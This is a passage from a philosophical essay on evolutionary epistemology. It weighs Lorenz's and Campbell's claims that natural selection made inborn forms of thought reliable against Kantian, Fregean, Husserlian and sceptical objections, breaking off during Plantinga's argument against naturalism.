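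Such a creature may be possible, but four apples of different sizes are still exactly four apples, and only the amount of apple is uncertain. Lorenz had treated a count as if it were a measurement. His account is much more convincing for perception, where we can sensibly ask how closely an image matches a thing.

### The water shrew

Lorenz's best example of a simpler apparatus was the water shrew. In new surroundings, a shrew creeps about, sniffing and feeling with its whiskers, and learns its paths by rote. It first masters short stretches of movement, which then join up until it can run the whole path fast with hardly any guidance from its senses. If someone removes an object that it usually jumps over, it loses its place, runs back to an earlier part of the path and tries again, like a child interrupted while reciting a poem. It cannot run the path backwards without learning it again.

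A shrew's path may wind so much that two loops almost touch, but the shrew never crosses from one to the other. Lorenz observed that a straight line is not always the best route for a shrew. The shrew would have to feel its way along the shortcut, which would take more time and energy than running the longer path from memory.

Rats soon find short cuts, but Lorenz kept a greylag goose that could find them and would not use them. The dark staircase to his room had frightened it as a gosling, and it had run to a window before climbing. It made this detour every evening from then on. One evening Lorenz forgot to let it in until late, and it rushed straight up the stairs. On the third step it stopped, stretched its neck and gave a warning call. Then it walked back down, made the detour to the window, and climbed the stairs calmly.

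The shrew's knowledge of space is correct but incomplete. The places on its path do come in the order it knows, but humans see that order along with many other relations the shrew misses. Lorenz thought we are probably missing just as much, and that some of our problems may have solutions as simple as stepping from one loop of the path to the next.

The rat provides better evidence of a true representation than the shrew does. A chain of memorised movements can lead to food without representing where anything is. But if a rat reaches its goal by a route it has never used, the simplest explanation is that it has the relative positions of the places roughly right. This is close to Boltzmann's standard for understanding a machine, which was to know what to do when something unforeseen happens.

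Lorenz treated causality in the same way. A dog that has often seen its keeper just before a meal will start to salivate when the keeper appears, as if the keeper were a reliable sign of food. Lorenz thought this was a simpler way of dealing with the fact that one event passes energy to another, which the human concept of cause also deals with. The human concept is more discriminating. Lightning regularly comes before thunder, but we can work out that it does not cause the thunder, because an electrical discharge produces both.

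It is doubtful that causation can be defined as a transfer of energy, since a gardener who forgets to water a plant causes its death without passing it any energy. The dog's habit, like the salamander's hunting, is at best evidence that some events regularly follow others, which is less than Kant claimed.

### How independent are the witnesses?

Lorenz argued that these different adaptations to one regularity should strengthen our belief that the regularity is real. He compared them to independent witnesses whose accounts of an event broadly agree without being identical, which makes a judge more confident that the event took place.

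The strength of this argument depends on whether the species evolved their dispositions independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a species has a 90 per cent chance of evolving a certain spatial disposition if space has a certain feature, and a 30 per cent chance if it does not, because the disposition might be useful for some other reason. Finding the disposition in one species then multiplies the odds that the feature is real by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Finding it in three species that evolved it separately multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. But if all three inherited it from one ancestor, it evolved only once, and the odds are multiplied by only 3.

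Shrews, rats and humans are all mammals, and they share more distant ancestors with geese. Much of their agreement could therefore be inherited from common ancestors rather than evolved independently. Gontier and Bradie, in *Acquiring Knowledge on Species-Specific Biorealities* (2017), give common descent as one reason why the worlds that different species live in overlap. Inherited agreement is still some evidence of fit to the world, because selection continues after species separate, and animals can lose traits that no longer help them, as some cave fish have lost their eyes. A disposition that has survived in many lineages and habitats has been tested more than one that arose recently.

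Traits that evolved independently are better evidence of what the world is like. Lorenz pointed out that fins, or something like them, evolved separately in fishes, reptiles, birds, mammals, squid, crayfish and several other groups. Donald Campbell used a similar example in his last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). A killer whale is more closely related to a bear than to a shark, yet the whale and the shark have similar shapes, muscles and fins because the same laws of hydrodynamics shaped them both. Those laws also shaped the squid, which started from a very different body.

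But Campbell noted that sharks and killer whales also share an interest in catching prey at speed. A jellyfish lives under the same physical laws and looks nothing like either. Similar bodies are therefore evidence of a similar problem, which depends on what the animals need as well as on what the world is like. They are still evidence about water, because speed would not require that shape if water did not resist movement as it does.

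A further difficulty is that zoologists interpret animals' behaviour using human concepts, however many species they study. They interpret a shrew's movements, for example, as a path through space as humans conceive it. Lorenz admitted that we can basically understand only the simpler precursors of our own forms of thought. If an animal dealt with the world in a way that had no counterpart in ours, we would not recognise it as evidence against our forms of thought. Experiments can partly correct for this. People cannot see ultraviolet light, for instance, but they have discovered that butterflies can. However, they discovered this using instruments and theories that already describe the world in terms of space and time, so the discovery doesn't provide a check on those forms.

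Some biologists also question whether different species represent the same world. Richard Lewontin, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called it bad biology to treat the environment as independent of the organisms in it. Beavers build dams, for example, and early photosynthetic organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen. Gontier and Bradie conclude that there is no constant outer world for organisms to represent, only a changing series of realities that different species construct. This goes too far, because a beaver changes where the water is but not how water behaves, and its dam holds only if it suits that behavior. Gontier and Bradie themselves say that physical and chemical laws limit what species can construct, and those laws are the sort of thing Lorenz thought different species' representations agreed about.

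### Campbell: substitutes for dangerous contact

Campbell edited the English translation of Lorenz's paper and extended its argument from inborn forms to knowledge of every kind. He set out his theory in 1960 and developed it at length in a 1974 chapter, "Evolutionary Epistemology". He claimed that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention, a process that requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve those selected.

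Campbell argued that a discovery made entirely by foresight would use only what the discoverer already knew. Anything really new has to go beyond that, so nobody can know beforehand which attempt will succeed. He called the attempts "blind" only in this sense, so they need not be random.

Most animals can learn that a cliff is there without falling off it. Campbell explained this by what he called vicarious processes, which substitute for direct and dangerous trials. Gary Cziko illustrates them in *Without Miracles* (1995) with a blind man who has to get out of an unfamiliar house. If he searches with only his hands, he may trip over furniture or fall downstairs before he finds the door. A cane makes the same search safer. With a device that emits infrared light and turns the reflections into a tone, higher for nearer objects, he can search the whole room without moving, much as a sighted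 person does by looking.

In 1974 Campbell arranged such processes in ten levels. The lowest level covers organisms without memory, such as bacteria. Cziko describes how *E. coli* keeps swimming in one direction while conditions improve, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Higher levels include habit, instinct, thought, imitation, language and science. An animal that thinks tries things out in memory or imagination instead of with its body. When a chimpanzee sits looking at a banana out of reach and then suddenly fetches a box to stand on, Campbell's theory implies that it has tried and rejected other arrangements in its head.

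The obvious objection is that good guesses are not blind. A mechanic whose car will not start, for example, does not check the exhaust. Campbell agreed that most hypotheses are wise, but replied that their wisdom must have come from earlier trials and never extends to the part of the solution that is new. This is a good reply to someone who thinks insight explains discovery, but it makes the theory hard to test, because Campbell could attribute whatever is intelligent about a guess to earlier selection and call the rest blind. The theory is easier to test where biologists can look for the mechanisms of variation and retention, as they have with genes.

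The idea of a substitute gives a better reason than the hoof does for thinking that evolved minds get things right. A hoof can keep the same shape wherever the horse goes, but a substitute protects an animal only if it varies with the danger. A cane is useful only if walls feel different from doorways, and eyes only if what the animal sees changes with what is in front of it. Like Boltzmann's pictures, though, a substitute does not need to resemble what it stands for. The blind man's device, for example, turns distance into pitch.

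Kant's categories, however, are more like the hoof, because our disposition to look for causes doesn't change with what is in front of us, as our perceptions do. Campbell's argument therefore supports our perception of a particular cliff, and probably our belief that stepping off it would hurt, better than it supports the general principle that every event has a cause.

Christensen and Hooker, in *The Organization of Knowledge* (1999), object that Campbell did not explain his central relation, that of one process standing for another. They think this relation depends on how the substitute process regulates an animal's behaviour and internal state, and that Campbell paid too little attention to how organisms are organised. On this view, the tap of the cane stands for the wall because of how the man uses it to steer.

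### Realism as a hypothesis

Campbell called his position hypothetical realism. He hypothesized that a world exists independently of our minds, and treated inborn forms as fallible guesses about it that selection has tested. He did not think that evolution proves the hypothesis, and he acknowledged the charge of circularity. If we assume that there is a world and that we sometimes describe it correctly, selection explains how we could have come to do so.

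In *Evolution and Cognition*, Campbell became more cautious about what selection can do. He had once counted any adapted body as knowledge, but now reserved the word for vicarious processes such as sight. He also stressed that the world is only one of the things that select our beliefs. He used the comparison of a mosaic of a street, which depends partly on the street and partly on the size and colours of the available stones. Smaller stones give a better picture, but the material always limits what it can show. Nerve cells and languages have similar limits, as well as structural requirements of their own.

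Selection does not always produce a fit with the world, either. Campbell remarked that languages split and spread much as species do, but Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, and Romanian would serve just as well there with a few extra words for gathering cork. We should trust a belief more when the thing it is about plausibly helped to select it. A detailed echo on a radar screen is good evidence of an aeroplane, but weaker evidence if the radar set could have produced the pattern by itself.

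Lorenz returned to the subject in his 1973 book *Behind the Mirror*. The mirror is the human mind, which reflects part of the world. Its back is the sense organs and brain that produce the reflection. These are real things that biologists can study, though philosophers had looked only into the mirror. Lorenz hoped to learn from them how far to trust the reflection. He found it inconceivable that selection had produced sense organs and a brain that grossly mislead us about the world in which they evolved.

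Gerhard Vollmer, a German physicist and philosopher, tried to say where we should stop trusting human intuition. He used the word "mesocosm", the world of middle-sized things, for the part of the world that our intuition fits. It runs roughly from millimetres to kilometres and from fractions of a second to decades, and includes speeds up to about that of a runner. Our ancestors threw stones and ran from animals, and an intuitive grasp of such movements helped them. None of them had to deal with an electron or with anything that moved at nearly the speed of light. Mistaken intuitions about such things are therefore what we should expect if selection made intuition reliable for the mesocosm.

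Vollmer's limit makes the case for realism more modest but also harder to dismiss. Intuition can still be wrong about things inside the mesocosm if the error made no difference to our ancestors' survival. For example, the Sun's apparent movement across the sky is slow and visible to everyone, but a person who takes it at face value will find food as easily as one who knows that the Earth turns.

In a related argument, the American philosopher W. V. Quine claimed in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that learning requires some inborn standard of similarity, because without one every new thing would seem equally like every old one. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle, for example, will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Quine used Darwin's theory to explain why our standards group things in ways that make our predictions come true. Creatures that always generalise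 wrongly, he wrote, "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

Quine did not think this made our inborn standards a guide to the basic structure of nature. Colour is one of the first things we notice when we judge whether two objects are alike, and it helps us find ripe fruit, but it has almost no place in fundamental physics. He thought people improve on these standards as they develop scientific theories, and may abandon them for theoretical purposes.

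### Popper's disagreement

Karl Popper agreed with Lorenz that expectations come before observation. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that we "actively try to impose regularities upon the world" rather than wait for repetition to teach them to us. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he gave the example of a newborn baby, which in some sense expects to be fed before it has learned this from experience. The expectation can still be false, because the baby's parents may abandon it. Popper argued that our inborn expectation of finding regularities can also be false, so Kant was right that we try to impose laws on nature but wrong to think that we must succeed.

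Lorenz also denied that the forms of thought are absolutely valid. But he believed that their long success should substantially raise our confidence in them, and that something real corresponds to every phenomenon they present to us. Popper, by contrast, did not think that passing any number of tests makes a theory more probable. For him, the survival of an inborn expectation shows only that it has not yet failed in a way that eliminated the organisms that had it.

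Popper's general claim is too strong for most people to live by, since nearly everyone trusts a bridge more after it has carried traffic for fifty years. But his caution is justified where the tests were easy or never took place. Gontier and Bradie point out that a species may survive because resources happen to be plentiful, and die out when those resources become scarce. The dodos of Mauritius had lived so long without large predators that they did not run from people, which did them no harm until sailors began to land there.

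## The Kantian and logical objection: origin is not validity

Lorenz and Popper disagreed about how much the long survival of an inborn belief should raise our confidence in it. Many Kantians and logicians think survival is the wrong kind of evidence. They argue that a biologist might explain why people everywhere believe that every event has a cause, or that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, without showing whether those beliefs are true or what entitles anyone to hold them.

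The worry is older than Darwin's theory. Kuhle and Kuhle quote a jibe by Johann Georg Hamann, who wrote against Kant in 1784. Hamann said that if mathematics is noble because it is universally and necessarily reliable, then human reason must rank below the infallible instinct of insects. An insect has no reasons for what it does, even if it never makes a mistake.

### Kant on implanted dispositions

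In the 1787 edition of his *Critique*, Kant discussed a hypothesis close to Lorenz's. He asked how a concept such as cause can agree with the objects of experience, and he compared the possible answers to the biological theories of his time. He likened the view that experience produces the concept to spontaneous generation, the theory that living things arise from lifeless matter. His own view, that the concept makes experience possible, he compared to epigenesis, in which an embryo forms its parts as it grows. He also described a middle position, a "preformation system", named after the theory that the embryo contains its parts ready-made. On this hypothesis, God planted dispositions to think in us and arranged for them to agree exactly with the laws of nature.

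Kant objected that the categories would lose their necessity if they were only implanted dispositions. If our concept of cause were such a disposition, we could not claim that sunlight must warm a stone, only that our nature prevents us from connecting the two in any other way. Kant added that this is exactly what a sceptic most wants. Nobody could argue with a person who did not feel the compulsion, since the dispute would be about how each person's mind happens to work.

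The objection seems to apply equally if natural selection takes the place of God. Selection better explains the agreement between mind and nature, because its mechanism is known, but it still implants only a disposition.

Kuhle and Kuhle think this comparison is unfair to Darwin, who was also arguing against a kind of preformation. Creationists believed that God had designed each species for its surroundings. Darwin replied that parts of South America, South Africa and Australia have very similar physical conditions but extremely different inhabitants. Australia's native grazers and hunters are marsupials, for example, while in Africa placental mammals fill the same roles. An animal's basic plan therefore comes from its ancestors, and nobody could deduce it from where the animal lives. Kuhle and Kuhle conclude that inborn structures do not depict the environment, and that evolutionary epistemologists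 cannot treat Kant's a priori as if they did.

That conclusion is too strong if it also rules out the looser fit Lorenz described, since kangaroos and antelopes both need teeth that can chew grass. But the example makes Kant's objection harder to answer. If our forms of thought depend partly on which ancestors we happened to have, they are even further from being necessary than if they depended only on the world.

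Boltzmann would have accepted all this, since he did not believe in necessary connections. Kant's argument shows that necessity is incompatible with a merely implanted origin, but it can't show by itself which of the two we should give up.

Kant's point about disagreement is easier to answer. Lorenz treated the inborn forms as hypotheses about the world. Someone who uses the concept of cause to say that sunlight warms stones is therefore making a claim about stones, not reporting a feeling, even if the concept is inborn. They can test the claim by putting a stone in the shade. But an evolutionist can't guarantee that the next stone, or every event without exception, will follow a rule.

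### Being true and being taken to be true

A related dispute concerned psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are laws about how minds in fact work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), this dispute occupied almost all of German-speaking philosophy between 1890 and 1914, the period in which Boltzmann gave his philosophical lectures. Supporters of psychologism argued that logic is about judgements and inferences, that these take place in people's minds, and that psychology is the science of what takes place there.

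Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician and a founder of modern logic, attacked psychologism in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He complained that the prevailing logic was "thoroughly infected by psychology" (English translation from *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege*, 1952). He traced the confusion to the phrase "law of thought", which can mean either a psychological law describing the conditions under which people accept something as true, or a law of logic describing what is true whether or not anyone accepts it. People ought to think in accordance with the laws of logic because those laws describe what is true, just as they ought to think in accordance with the laws of physics.

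Frege had already mocked the evolutionary version of the mistake in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He imagined astronomers who hesitate to calculate events in the remote past because the idea of number is a product of evolution and twice two might not have been four yet. Perhaps creatures then believed it was five, and natural selection later replaced this belief with a better one. The worry is absurd because the positions of the planets, which the astronomers are calculating, do not depend on what any creature believes.

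Frege's main opponent was the philosopher Benno Erdmann, who held that the laws of logic are necessary only for beings who think as we do. Frege asked what we should conclude if we met beings who rejected our laws. Erdmann would have to admit that their laws were valid for them and ours for us, but Frege thought we would regard these beings as insane. A psychological logician who merely recorded the difference would not answer the question of which side was right.

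Frege accepted that logical justification ends with the most basic laws of logic. Human nature may force us to accept these laws, but in his view, saying so changes the subject from logic to psychology or biology. His argument therefore shows that biology can't justify the laws, but it offers no other justification for them.

It is also unclear whether such beings are possible. Conant's *Search for Logically Alien Thought* traces the problem of illogical thought from Kant and Frege to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that to draw a limit to thought we would have to be able to think what lies on both sides of it. If visitors from another planet seemed to assert both that it is raining and that it is not, we would have good reason to suspect our translation before deciding that they had a different logic.

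The philosopher Barry Stroud raised the corresponding problem for biology in "Evolution and the Necessities of Thought" (1981). To explain a trait by selection, a biologist compares it with rivals that did worse. This is fairly easy for the habit of expecting causes. The rival might be an animal that treated every rustle in the grass as an isolated event. We can imagine a chaotic world in which that animal would have done better, because looking for causes would have wasted energy.

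The principle of non-contradiction is different. We can imagine an animal that reaches for a fruit and at the same moment pulls away because it also takes the fruit not to be there. But we can't describe a world that would have rewarded this animal because the fruit was both there and not there. Selection might explain how animals came to reason consistently. It can't explain why consistency is correct in our world as opposed to some other, if there is no other world in which it would be incorrect. (A few logicians do think that some contradictions are true, and they have constructed systems in which it does not follow that everything is true.)

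### Husserl against a logic for one species

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, had once accepted psychologism himself. In *Logische Untersuchungen*, Husserl (1913) recalled that he had begun with the prevailing conviction that psychology would explain how deductive science works. He came to doubt that this was compatible with the objectivity of mathematics. To excuse the harshness of his criticism of psychologism, he quoted Goethe's remark that people are hardest on the errors they have just given up.

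The first volume of Husserl's *Logical Investigations*, the *Prolegomena*, appeared in 1900 and set the terms of the German debate. Husserl argued that if the laws of logic were psychological laws, they would be vague and only probable, as the laws of psychology are, and they would have to be about mental events. But the rule "if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C" is exact, and it is not about anyone's thoughts.

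These arguments convince mainly people who already agree. Moritz Schlick pointed out in 1910 that one could just as well conclude that some psychological laws are exact, since inferences are mental processes and the rules of logic are exact. Gerardus Heymans, a Dutch psychologist, maintained that we know the principle of non-contradiction only as something that probably all human beings accept, and that it seems more certain than other psychological laws because we test it every hour of our lives. Jack Meiland replied in 1976 that the laws of logic might be true because of facts about minds without mentioning minds, just as the laws of planetary motion are true because of gravity but do not mention it.

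Husserl's most ambitious argument was that psychologism undermines itself. If logic is valid only for humans, then the same thought could be true for our species and false for another. Husserl considered this absurd, because the meaning of "true" rules out a thought and its denial both being true. He added that the existence of the world would become relative too, since the world is what all factual truths together describe.

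Critics replied that Husserl had assumed what he needed to prove. A relativist can say without contradiction that a thought is true-for-humans and false-for-Martians. Wilhelm Jerusalem, writing in 1905, thought the problem could not arise, because two species with completely different minds would have no thoughts in common. This saves relativism from contradiction but gives up much of what made it interesting. If the Martians can't think any of our thoughts, they can't disagree with us, and it is hard to see how their logic conflicts with ours.

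Erdmann himself replied in 1907 that we know only from experience that we think and how we think. Because human thinking developed from simpler forms of mental life, he argued, we have no right to rule out that it will become more complex and require different norms. But he stressed that this was only a possibility, and thought we had no reason to expect it. Boltzmann had made almost the same claim at Clark University.

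Meiland questioned how Erdmann could think a conflicting logic was possible, since Erdmann also believed that our logic sets the limits of what we can think. In 1978, Remmel Nunn suggested an answer using the example of a computer designed to always make a certain logical mistake. The computer can't detect the mistake because the faulty rule is one of those it uses to check for errors. We can understand this about the machine, so we can also understand by analogy that our own logic might have a similar fault, even though we can't say what the correct rule would be.

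Nunn's example supports the idea that our logic might be wrong well, but it supports the idea that different species have different truths poorly. We say the computer makes a mistake because we think there is a correct answer that it fails to reach. If its rules were simply valid for it, there would be no fault to detect.

### How much of this applies to Boltzmann?

Boltzmann's main claim was that inherited laws of thought can be wrong. This assumes the distinction Frege accused his opponents of ignoring, between what is true and what people take to be true. Boltzmann's example of the antipodes depends on the same distinction, since a whole community could find antipodes inconceivable while people were living on the far side of the globe. He and Frege agreed that an inborn compulsion to believe something does not prove it true.

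Boltzmann's definition of truth is more vulnerable. It says that true beliefs are those that lead "us" to correct deeds, so it depends on who "we" are. If a belief helps humans act successfully but leads another species to disaster, the definition seems to make it true for humans and false for the other species, which is the position Husserl attacked. Boltzmann's argument against Kant doesn't need this definition and would be stronger without it, because it is easier to explain how a useful law of thought could be false if truth and usefulness are different things.

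Mach was a more direct target. He regarded science as an economy of thought, saving effort by condensing many experiences into a few formulas, and he connected this economy with biological needs. Husserl accepted this economy as an explanation of why people use symbols and calculating methods. But he argued that it could not be the basis of logic, because we need logic to decide which ways of thinking are economical. Guessing the product of two large numbers takes less effort than multiplying them on paper, but we regard the written method as economical because it gives the right answer with less work than counting would. Mach later replied that he could keep logical and biological questions apart, and that he would still want to investigate the biological ones even if the logical analysis were complete. He thereby granted Husserl's point without giving up much of his own position.

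Boltzmann's proposal to test the laws of thought by experience depends on logic in the same way, because a failed prediction counts against a theory only if we can infer from the failure that something in the theory is false. But this inference needs only a very small part of what he called laws of thought. He could keep that part and still revise the conservation of matter, the belief that every continuous curve has a slope, and the principle that every event has a cause. The logical objection is therefore strongest for the rules Boltzmann was least interested in changing. It does almost nothing to protect the causal principle, which even Kant thought people could deny without contradiction.

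### Using reason to explain reason

The charge of circularity is broader. Kuhle and Kuhle argue that Darwin's theory, being scientific, ultimately depends on synthetic a priori judgements. If it also shows that the sources of such judgements are contingent products of evolution, it seems to contradict itself. Evolutionary theory describes generations that follow one another in time, it requires that traits cause differences in the number of offspring, and biologists have to draw inferences from fossils and living species to support it. Because the theory already depends on time, cause and inference, it does not look like a promising way to find out whether we should trust them.

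Although Husserl opposed psychologism, he defended it against a similar charge of circularity. He distinguished between using the laws of logic as premises and following them as rules. A psychologist who reasons correctly follows these laws but doesn't need to include them among the theory's assumptions, so basing logic on psychology is not viciously circular. The same distinction helps evolutionary epistemologists with logic, but not with time and cause, because the theory of natural selection is partly about what happened earlier and what caused what.

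Even so, we can use a faculty to investigate itself. In the 1790s the chemist John Dalton used his own eyes and ears to work out that he was colour-blind, by comparing how flowers and ribbons looked to him with what other people reported. His investigation would have been useless only as a reply to someone who doubted that any human sense was reliable.

Campbell replied to the charge of circularity by giving up the search for foundations and proposing what he called an "epistemology of the other one." A psychologist watching a rat in a maze can check how well the rat's expectations match the passages, because the psychologist can see the whole maze. Campbell wanted to study human knowledge in the same way, with people in the position of the rat. Because this method takes the investigator's own knowledge for granted, it cannot answer the question of what entitles the psychologist to believe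 in the maze. Kant was asking this kind of question about objective knowledge.

Quine took a bolder view in "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969), arguing that science and epistemology contain each other. Epistemology is part of science because it investigates how human beings get from sensory stimulation to theories about the world. Science is also part of the subject matter of epistemology, because human beings produced it in this way. Quine thought that worries about circularity had little point once philosophers had stopped trying to derive science from something more certain. But on his view, no principle can get support from outside science. If physicists found that they could do better without the causal principle, Quine would have no further grounds for keeping it.

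Vollmer called the circle harmless, since he was not trying to provide an ultimate justification. He wanted our account of the world to fit with our account of how we know about it, and a theory can fail that test. If biology implied that primates could not perceive or reason reliably, we would have to doubt the biologists' own conclusions, and some philosophers argue that Darwin's theory has roughly this effect. But a theory that passes could still be false, since fiction can also be consistent.

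It isn't clear that the critics can avoid circularity much better. In 1910 Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, accused Husserl of circular reasoning for calling the laws of logic self-evident and then explaining self-evidence by the validity of those laws. Anyone who investigates reason has to use it, and Kant had to rely on inference when he argued about the conditions of experience. Circularity is therefore a serious objection to an evolutionist who claims to have *proved* that our forms of thought are reliable, as Lorenz sometimes came close to doing. It is a much weaker objection to hypothetical realism, which only claims to offer the best available account.

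### Causes and reasons for belief

Even if the circularity is harmless, Quine's project may leave out justification. The American philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in 1988 that the project was not epistemology at all, because it replaced reasons for belief with causes. A belief has to be justified to count as knowledge, and to call it justified is to evaluate it. Quine wanted to describe how sensory stimulation causes people to produce theories, but a cause of a belief is not necessarily a reason for it. A blow on the head might cause someone to believe, correctly, that it is Tuesday, but the blow would not be evidence that it is Tuesday.

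Quine had already said in 1986 that he did not want to get rid of norms. He regarded normative epistemology as a branch of engineering, the technology of finding the truth. Engineers can tell us what we ought to do if we want a bridge to stay up, and scientists can similarly tell us what we ought to do if we want our predictions to come true.

An argument Richard Kroner made in 1909, during the dispute over psychologism, shows where this stops working. He pointed out that some statements about what people ought to do depend on facts. For example, anyone who wants to ride a horse well ought to be able to control it, because riding well is impossible otherwise. But he thought that the basic norm of logic, that everyone who reasons ought to think what is true, does not depend on a fact in this way.

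Biologists and psychologists can supply many norms of the first type. They can find out that people judge risks badly in certain situations and recommend ways to do better. They may even explain why human beings care about truth. But if we took our goal from natural selection as well, we would have to approve of any false belief that helped people to have more children. Quine's engineers have to take the goal of truth from somewhere else. Most people will grant this modest assumption, but Kim is right that biology does not provide it.

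Some evolutionary epistemologists would reject this limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rupert Riedl, an Austrian zoologist who developed Lorenz's ideas, thought that biology could compete with traditional epistemology on its own questions, while Peter Munz was among those who wanted to drop those questions. Campbell's view that biology and traditional epistemology complement each other is the easiest to defend against Kim. On this view, evolutionary findings can rule out some norms even if they can't establish any. For example, it would be pointless to tell people to check each new belief for consistency with everything else they believe, because no human brain could do it.

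### Can biology and Kant divide the work?

This suggests a compromise in which biologists explain what is a priori in the sense of inborn, while philosophers continue to decide what is a priori in the constitutive and justificatory senses. If these subjects do not overlap, the two fields' conclusions cannot conflict.

The compromise works well for mathematics. Kuhle and Kuhle give the example of Eratosthenes, who measured the Earth in the third century BC. At noon on the summer solstice, the sun was directly overhead at Syene in southern Egypt, while at Alexandria it was 7.2 degrees from the vertical. If the sun's rays are parallel and the two cities lie on the same meridian, geometry shows that the angle between them at the centre of the Earth is also 7.2 degrees. This is one fiftieth of a full circle, because

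*360 / 7.2 = 50*

The distance between the cities was 5,000 stadia, so the circumference of the Earth had to be 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 stadia. Eratosthenes could have been wrong about the distance, the angle or the positions of the cities, which only observation could settle, but no observation could have changed what followed from them in Euclid's geometry. Kuhle and Kuhle argue that selection can't have produced this kind of necessity, because nothing in an animal's surroundings could make a valid proof invalid. Selection could at most have affected how good people were at following a proof.

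Kuhle and Kuhle trace the necessity to the explicit rules of systems that people construct. Frege would have objected. He argued that mathematicians no more create things by defining them than a geographer creates a sea by drawing lines on a map and naming the area inside them the Yellow Sea. Once mathematicians choose Euclid's axioms or others, what follows from them is fixed. So even the a priori that Kuhle and Kuhle regard as a human invention depends on logical relations that nobody invented.

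The compromise works less well for causality, because biology bears on Kant's claims about the conditions of experience more than the compromise assumes. He held, for instance, that we can experience objects only if we can be conscious of ourselves as the subject of all our experiences. Kuhle and Kuhle consider this refuted, because many vertebrates combine their sense impressions into objects, but outside our species only apes have self-consciousness, and only in a rudimentary form. A Kantian can reply that a salamander which sees a fly doesn't have experience in Kant's sense, because it makes no judgement about the fly that could be true or false. This reply is fair, but it narrows Kant's claim. The categories are then conditions of making objective judgements, and animals evidently survive in an orderly world without them.

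The justificatory sense is not completely separate from biology either. The origin of a belief does not make it true or false, but it can affect whether we should keep trusting it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right whenever the temperature is 20 degrees. Someone who finds out that it is stuck no longer has any reason to believe the reading, even though it may be correct.

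## The sceptical objection: selection rewards usefulness, not truth

A defeater is a reason to give up a belief or to stop trusting its source, such as finding out that a thermometer is stuck. Some philosophers think Darwin's theory gives us a defeater for our own minds. Selection favours whatever helps animals leave offspring. If false beliefs can do that as well as true ones, the survival of our ancestors is no evidence that they were right about anything. We would then have no reason to think our inborn forms of thought were even good guesses.

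### Errors that preserved life

Friedrich Nietzsche gave an early version of this view in "The origin of the logical", a section of *The Gay Science* (1882). He argued that logic grew out of something illogical. An animal that is slow to treat a new plant as the same food it ate yesterday, or a new shape as the same kind of enemy, is less likely to survive than one that guesses at once. Nietzsche thought that no two things are identical, so the quick guesser is, strictly speaking, wrong. He added that beings who reasoned differently may have been closer to the truth but died out.

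Nietzsche listed other errors that people inherited because they helped to preserve the species, including the beliefs that some things endure, that there are substances and bodies, and that our will is free. He later called Kant's synthetic a priori judgements the falsest opinions and also the most indispensable. Boltzmann told almost the same history, but he thought the surviving ideas were mostly correct.

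Nietzsche's example doesn't establish that inherited beliefs are mostly errors. To eat safely, an animal has to treat two berries as alike in being edible, and they often are. It would be mistaken only if it took them to be alike in every respect, which it doesn't need to do. Nietzsche also could not have known that inherited beliefs were errors if people could think nothing else. He accepted that truth had eventually appeared, although very late and as the weakest form of knowledge.

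Georg Simmel went further in an 1895 essay on selection and the theory of knowledge. The usual evolutionary view was that truth exists independently of us, that knowing it is useful, and that selection therefore produced minds that could know it. Simmel thought independent truth was unnecessary to this explanation. In his account, countless ideas occur to people, selection preserves the ones that lead to useful actions, and "true" is only our name for those ideas.

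If Simmel is right, a belief can't be useful in the long run and still be false, so the sceptic's worry disappears. Boltzmann's practical criterion of truth has the same effect. But it is easy to describe a false belief that stays useful. Suppose villagers avoid a lake because they believe that a spirit drowns swimmers, when the lake is full of crocodiles. Their belief saves lives, even though there is no spirit. Simmel could reply that the belief is useful only up to a point, since a villager who waded in to bring the spirit a gift would soon be attacked. That is correct, but the attack would come from crocodiles that were in the lake before anyone found it useful to believe in them.

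### Darwin's doubt

Darwin described a narrower worry in his July 1881 letter *To William Graham*, a philosopher whose book *The Creed of Science* he was reading. He wrote that the book had expressed his inward conviction that the universe is not the result of chance. But he then felt a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals were at all trustworthy. He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind, if it had any.

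Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, traces Darwin's doubt through his letters and autobiography and finds that it was always about abstruse metaphysical and religious questions, or about beliefs that rest on intuition instead of evidence. In 1860, for example, Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that the question of God was too profound for the human intellect, and that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton. Modern sceptics often quote the passage from the letter to Graham as if Darwin had doubted human knowledge in general, but in the same letter he took for granted that the law of gravitation holds on the moon.

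Graham was not persuaded. In the surviving extract of his reply, *From William Graham*, he pointed out that our reasoning also developed from that of animals, and that nobody thinks less of it for that reason. He asked why intuition should be any different.

Darwin can answer this if selection had more opportunity to correct practical reasoning than convictions about ultimate questions. A hunter who reasons badly about tracks goes hungry, but a false conviction about why the universe exists does its holder no harm. Graham himself noted that people can use general agreement to check what they see, but not their intuitions.

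### Plantinga's argument

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a Christian, turned the doubt into a general argument, first published in 1991. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he defines naturalism as the belief that there is no God or anything like God. He claims that nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept both naturalism and evolution. He does not object to evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided.

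His first premise is that if both are true, the probability that our minds are reliable, in the sense that the great majority of our beliefs are true, is either low or inscrutable (impossible to estimate). He quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that the main task of a nervous system is to get the parts of the body where they should be so that the organism survives, and that "truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost."

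Whether this makes reliable minds improbable depends on how beliefs affect behaviour. Plantinga imagines creatures like us on another planet and considers four possibilities. Their beliefs might have no effect on their behaviour. They might affect it only through their physical properties, as patterns of nerve cells, and not through their content (what the creatures believe). The content might affect behaviour in ways that harm the creatures, or in ways that help them survive.

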